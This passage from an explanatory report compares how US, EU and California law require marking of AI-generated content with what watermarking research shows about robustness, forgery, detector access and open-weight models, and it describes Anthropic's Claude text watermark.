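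Fairoze and colleagues suggest that removal may become harder as the components get closer to human vision. If the watermark survived every edit that left a picture looking the same, removing it would require visibly changing the picture. This would protect a particular image, such as a portrait, but it would not stop the attack in Zhang and colleagues' impossibility theorem. For example, a propagandist who needs a convincing photo of a flooded street may not care which street it shows.

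## Watermark requirements in US, EU and California law

A US executive order of October 2023 addressed watermarks but did not oblige companies to use them. The EU and California have required companies to mark AI-generated content since 2 August 2026. Both laws call for durable marks, but paraphrasing defeats Fairoze's text watermark, and the image watermark still needs a better embedding.

| | US Executive Order 14110 | EU AI Act, Article 50 | California AI Transparency Act |
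|---|---|---|---|
| Who must mark content | No company | Providers of generative AI systems | Anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California |
| Media | Images, video, audio and text, in its definition of watermarking | Images, video, audio and text | Images, video and audio |
| Durability | "typically difficult to remove" | "robust", as far as technically feasible | "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with", where technically feasible |
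| Status in December 2026 | Revoked | In force | In force, with major amendments since 30 September |

### The US order

According to Zhao and colleagues, President Biden's order gave several federal agencies 240 days to report on the best ways to detect, label and track synthetic content, and the government planned to base guidance for its own agencies on the report. The order's definition of watermarking included difficulty of removal, so Fairoze's text scheme would arguably not have counted.

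President Trump revoked the order in 2025. Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025), in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, argue that such reversals make companies reluctant to invest in watermarks that the next government may not want. Congress had not passed a replacement by August 2026, when the law firm Morgan Lewis, in *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), described federal efforts as still in their early stages.

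### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark their systems' output in a machine-readable format so that it can be detected as AI-generated, but doesn't specify a technique. Recital 133, an explanatory passage in the act, mentions watermarks and cryptographic methods as options. Separately, anyone who publishes a deepfake, or AI-generated text on a matter of public interest, must label it for readers.

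The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, gives companies a practical way to comply. According to the code, marks should be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable", as far as technically feasible, and enforcement will focus on whether signatories keep to it. Systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

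### California's act

California passed its AI Transparency Act (SB 942) in 2024. The legislature later postponed the start from January to August 2026, then rewrote much of the act through SB 1000, which took effect on 30 September. The original act applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users. As the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), SB 1000 removed that threshold and dropped a requirement to offer users a visible label.

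Companies still have to include a "latent disclosure", information that a viewer does not readily perceive. It must give the names of the company and the system, the system's version, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. It can contain these details or link to a permanent website that lists them. The requirement doesn't cover text, so the act wouldn't require a watermark like Fairoze's in a chatbot's answer.

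The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. Only public authorities can sue. From January 2027, large online platforms must detect provenance data and show it to users. From 2028, makers of cameras and recorders must let users include such data in what they record.

### How Anthropic complies with the EU rules

Anthropic introduced its text watermark to comply with the AI Act, and applies it worldwide because the company has no lasting way to limit the watermark by region. The watermark contains nothing that identifies the user. By early December 2026, Anthropic had added it to many models released before August. Six of the older models may not watermark text reliably if a developer changes settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words.

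Law enforcement, educational institutions and some businesses that the act requires to check their own Claude output can also apply to use the restricted detector.

Anthropic admits that a positive result shows only that Claude was probably involved at some point. If Claude translates a Polish novel into English, it chooses every English word, so the translation carries the watermark even though a person invented the story. If Claude only corrects an essay's grammar, it may change too few words for the detector to find the watermark. Computer code also carries a weaker watermark than most prose because much of it has to be exact.

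A negative result is just as inconclusive, partly because another company's model may have written the text. Anthropic's list of limitations does not include forgery.

### Robustness in the two laws

The comparison below applies the definitions in Fairoze's papers to these laws. Fairoze does not test the laws' wording phrase by phrase in those papers and has not stated the views in this comparison.

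California law requires the mark to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", which is a stronger kind of robustness than most watermarks offer. No watermark is permanent, because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, it can only be robust to some changes. No detector can recognise a picture after someone has replaced it with a different one. "Extraordinarily difficult" suggests resistance to people who are trying to remove the mark. Fairoze's image theorem covers only ordinary degradation, so even with a perfect embedding it would not show that the watermark met California's standard.

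The EU's requirement that marks be "robust" may mean only that they survive ordinary edits, but Article 50 does not list those edits. California's SB 1000, as CalMatters (2026) reproduces it, excuses companies from disclosing that their AI made only a "minor modification", such as cropping, resizing, sharpening, adjusting the colour or converting the file format. These edits would also make a reasonable test of robustness. A regulator could crop and resize a marked picture, convert it to another format, and check whether the company's tool still detected the mark.

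Signed metadata would be easy to test this way and would often fail, because format conversion can strip it. It does follow an industry standard, as California requires. But a company that relied on metadata alone would struggle to argue that nothing more durable was feasible for photographs, since Google already watermarks images on a large scale.

### Forgery in the two laws

Neither California's law nor the EU's clearly requires watermarks to be unforgeable. SB 1000 added "or tamper with" to California's wording. Digital signatures would help against tampering, because changing the date in a signed disclosure breaks the signature. The act defines digital signatures but does not require AI companies to use them in their disclosures. Its wording also protects only disclosures that are already in place, so it does not cover someone who adds an AI company's mark to a genuine photo of police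 violence so that people dismiss it as fake. The word "reliable" in the EU law might cover such false positives, but it could also refer only to accidental errors.

This omission is common. In *AI Watermarking*, Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) analysed 43 US and EU bills and laws dating from 2022 to early 2025. Two of the four researchers had also worked on the survey with Fairoze. Robustness was the only technical property the team found, and only ten of the texts mentioned it.

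They describe two situations in which the lack of unforgeability matters. In the first, a company is falsely accused of generating an offensive image. This can happen because an attacker can learn to imitate most watermarks by studying enough genuine examples. In the second, a company tries to prove that it generated an image by showing that the image carries its mark. This usually proves nothing, because the company can construct a key afterwards to fit any image.

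A law can't simply require one watermark test to be both perfectly robust and perfectly unforgeable, because a robust test would still find the watermark in a safety instruction after someone deleted the word "not". Zhao and colleagues, including Fairoze, suggest giving one watermark both a robust test for finding AI-generated content and an exact test for holding a company responsible. Digital signatures would let anyone run the exact test. Lawmakers could require the robust test for labelling and the exact test for lawsuits, but neither EU nor California law makes this distinction.

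The survey's general advice to lawmakers is to match legal requirements to what watermarks can do, and to recognise that different techniques do different things. Fábrega and colleagues go further and argue that lawmakers should help decide how to balance a watermark's competing properties, because the right balance depends on the purpose of the law.

### Who can check

California requires each company to offer a free, public verification tool. Users must be able to upload a file or submit a link, and other software must be able to query the tool. The company may keep only the personal information it strictly needs to comply with the act, which partly answers Fairoze's concern about privacy.

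The tool does not have to make the watermark publicly detectable in Fairoze's sense, though. The company can run it on its own servers and keep the key secret, so a court would still depend on the defendant. SB 1000 lets companies use another organisation's tool instead, which would help if that organisation were independent. It also lets them restrict access to prevent misuse.

Article 50 requires content to be detectable but does not specify who should be able to detect it. A 2023 European Parliament briefing, which Fábrega and colleagues quote, suggested that detection could be open to the public. Anthropic considers its restricted detector consistent with the code.

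Nemecek and colleagues oppose full public access to watermark detectors because attackers could use it to remove or forge watermarks. They would rather have independent auditors submit test content to a detector that limits the number of queries. Their objection is weaker for a signature-based detector, because access to one would mainly help attackers remove watermarks rather than forge them.

The EU's demand for "interoperable" methods also favours public keys. A newspaper that receives an anonymous text may have to query a separate detector for each AI company. A common detector could safely contain every company's public signature key, but if the companies shared secret keys, they could forge one another's marks. PPC Land's *Claude text gains invisible watermarks across 5 Anthropic products* gives 2 February 2027 as the code's deadline for interoperable detection.

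### What "technically feasible" leaves open

Some limit of this kind is necessary, especially for text. Fábrega and colleagues found that in every bill requiring AI companies to add marks, the duty was broad enough to cover output that no watermark can mark, such as the opening sentence of *Moby Dick*. Fairoze's scheme could not mark short chatbot answers either.

But a company cannot tell from the phrase how robust its watermark has to be. The standard changes whenever researchers publish a better method, and there may be no single best one. Fábrega and colleagues give the example of one watermark that survives cropping but not compression, and another that does the reverse. Maximum robustness can also conflict with quality. A visible mark covering the entire picture would be very hard to remove but would make the picture useless.

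SB 1000 made the phrase "to the extent it is technically feasible" harder to interpret. In the earlier version, preserved in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3*, the phrase applied to the requirement that a disclosure be difficult to remove. The new version puts the phrase at the start, so it applies to the whole duty to include a disclosure that meets a list of criteria. A company might argue that it doesn't have to include any disclosure if it can't meet every criterion. The wording allows that reading, but a court would probably reject it because it would leave the act with little effect.

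The amount of information California requires is less of an obstacle, because the state allows a link to it. Fábrega and colleagues warn that such details may not fit into a watermark itself. They note that text watermarks typically carry only a few bits, but California's duty does not cover text. The 136-bit version of Google's image watermark has room for a standard 128-bit identifier, which could point to a record with the remaining details. As with the signature database that Fairoze and colleagues considered, this works only while somebody keeps the record online.

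### Open-weight models

Anthropic adds its watermark through the sampler, the program that picks each word using the probabilities the model's weights produce. Anthropic controls the sampler because it runs Claude on its own servers, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can use an ordinary sampler that adds no watermark.

People who run an open-weight model also can't properly apply Fairoze's text watermark, even if they want to, because that requires the developer's secret key, which the developer can't safely release with the model.

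A developer could instead train the weights to produce marked output, leaving no separate watermarking step to switch off. But people who have the weights can retrain them. Fábrega and colleagues conclude that all existing watermarks for open models are trivially easy to remove, and that it is unclear whether a durable one is possible.

The AI Act exempts many free and open-source systems from its other rules, but not from Article 50. California's act applies to anyone who produces a publicly accessible system, including a developer who gives it away. If the developer learns that an identifiable licensee has altered the system so that it no longer complies, the developer has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee. A notified licensee has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and must report back. Developers do not have to monitor licensees, so somebody who removes the watermark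 at home is unlikely to receive a notice.

From January 2027, California also bars websites that offer models for download from knowingly offering systems that fail to meet the disclosure requirements. This could keep altered models off the best-known sites, but people could still share them privately. It is also unclear how a site should treat weights that come with a watermarking sampler any user can replace.

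### Mandates that stop only casual misuse

A watermark that is easy to remove can still be useful, because most people won't try. Zhao and colleagues think such watermarks are especially useful when being caught has no consequences, such as when an AI company filters AI-generated pictures out of its training data. They add that a company could publish its key if the only goals are good quality and few detection errors.

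A legal requirement also changes companies' incentives. OpenAI developed a text watermark but did not release it. Its reasons included the stigma for non-native speakers who use AI legitimately and how easily the watermark could be removed. In a survey, 30% of users said they would stop using ChatGPT if it had a watermark. Nemecek and colleagues explain that a company that acts alone risks losing users to competitors that don't mark their output. A rule for all companies reduces that risk. In September 2025, Fábrega and colleagues knew of only three companies that had deployed imperceptible watermarks: Google, Meta and Amazon. By the end of July 2026, about 190 organisations had signed the EU code. TechWyse's *Anthropic Embeds Invisible Watermarks in All Claude Text Under EU AI Act* lists OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral among those that committed to marking and detection.

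Nemecek and colleagues reply that adoption alone may be symbolic, because without a required score on a common test, a company can install a weak watermark and announce that it complies. They tried Google's SynthID-Text on five responses from a small open model. The detector recognised four of the originals but none of the ten paraphrases and summaries. The test was very small, and even those four scored barely above the detection threshold, so it shows little about SynthID-Text in general. But neither Article 50 nor California's act sets a numerical threshold that a regulator could use to judge whether such a result was acceptable. Nemecek and colleagues propose a shared set of tests, independent audits and a public register of the results.

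People may also trust unmarked content more than they should. In *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), the office of Senator Josh Becker, who wrote SB 1000, presents the act as a tool that helps voters and journalists check where content came from. The office acknowledges that transparency alone cannot prevent election misinformation. A campaign volunteer who makes a poster with a commercial image generator will usually leave the mark in place, but a propagandist can use an open-weight model with no watermark. Voters who have learned to look for marks may then take the unmarked fake for a real photo.

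Lawmakers have sometimes tried to make up for weak watermarks by banning their removal. Fábrega and colleagues found such bans in seven of the bills they studied. They warn that a ban could make it a crime to compress a picture or tidy the spacing in a document, and could deter researchers who test how easily watermarks come off. Only one of the seven, from Ohio, limited the ban to people who intended to conceal that the content was AI-generated.
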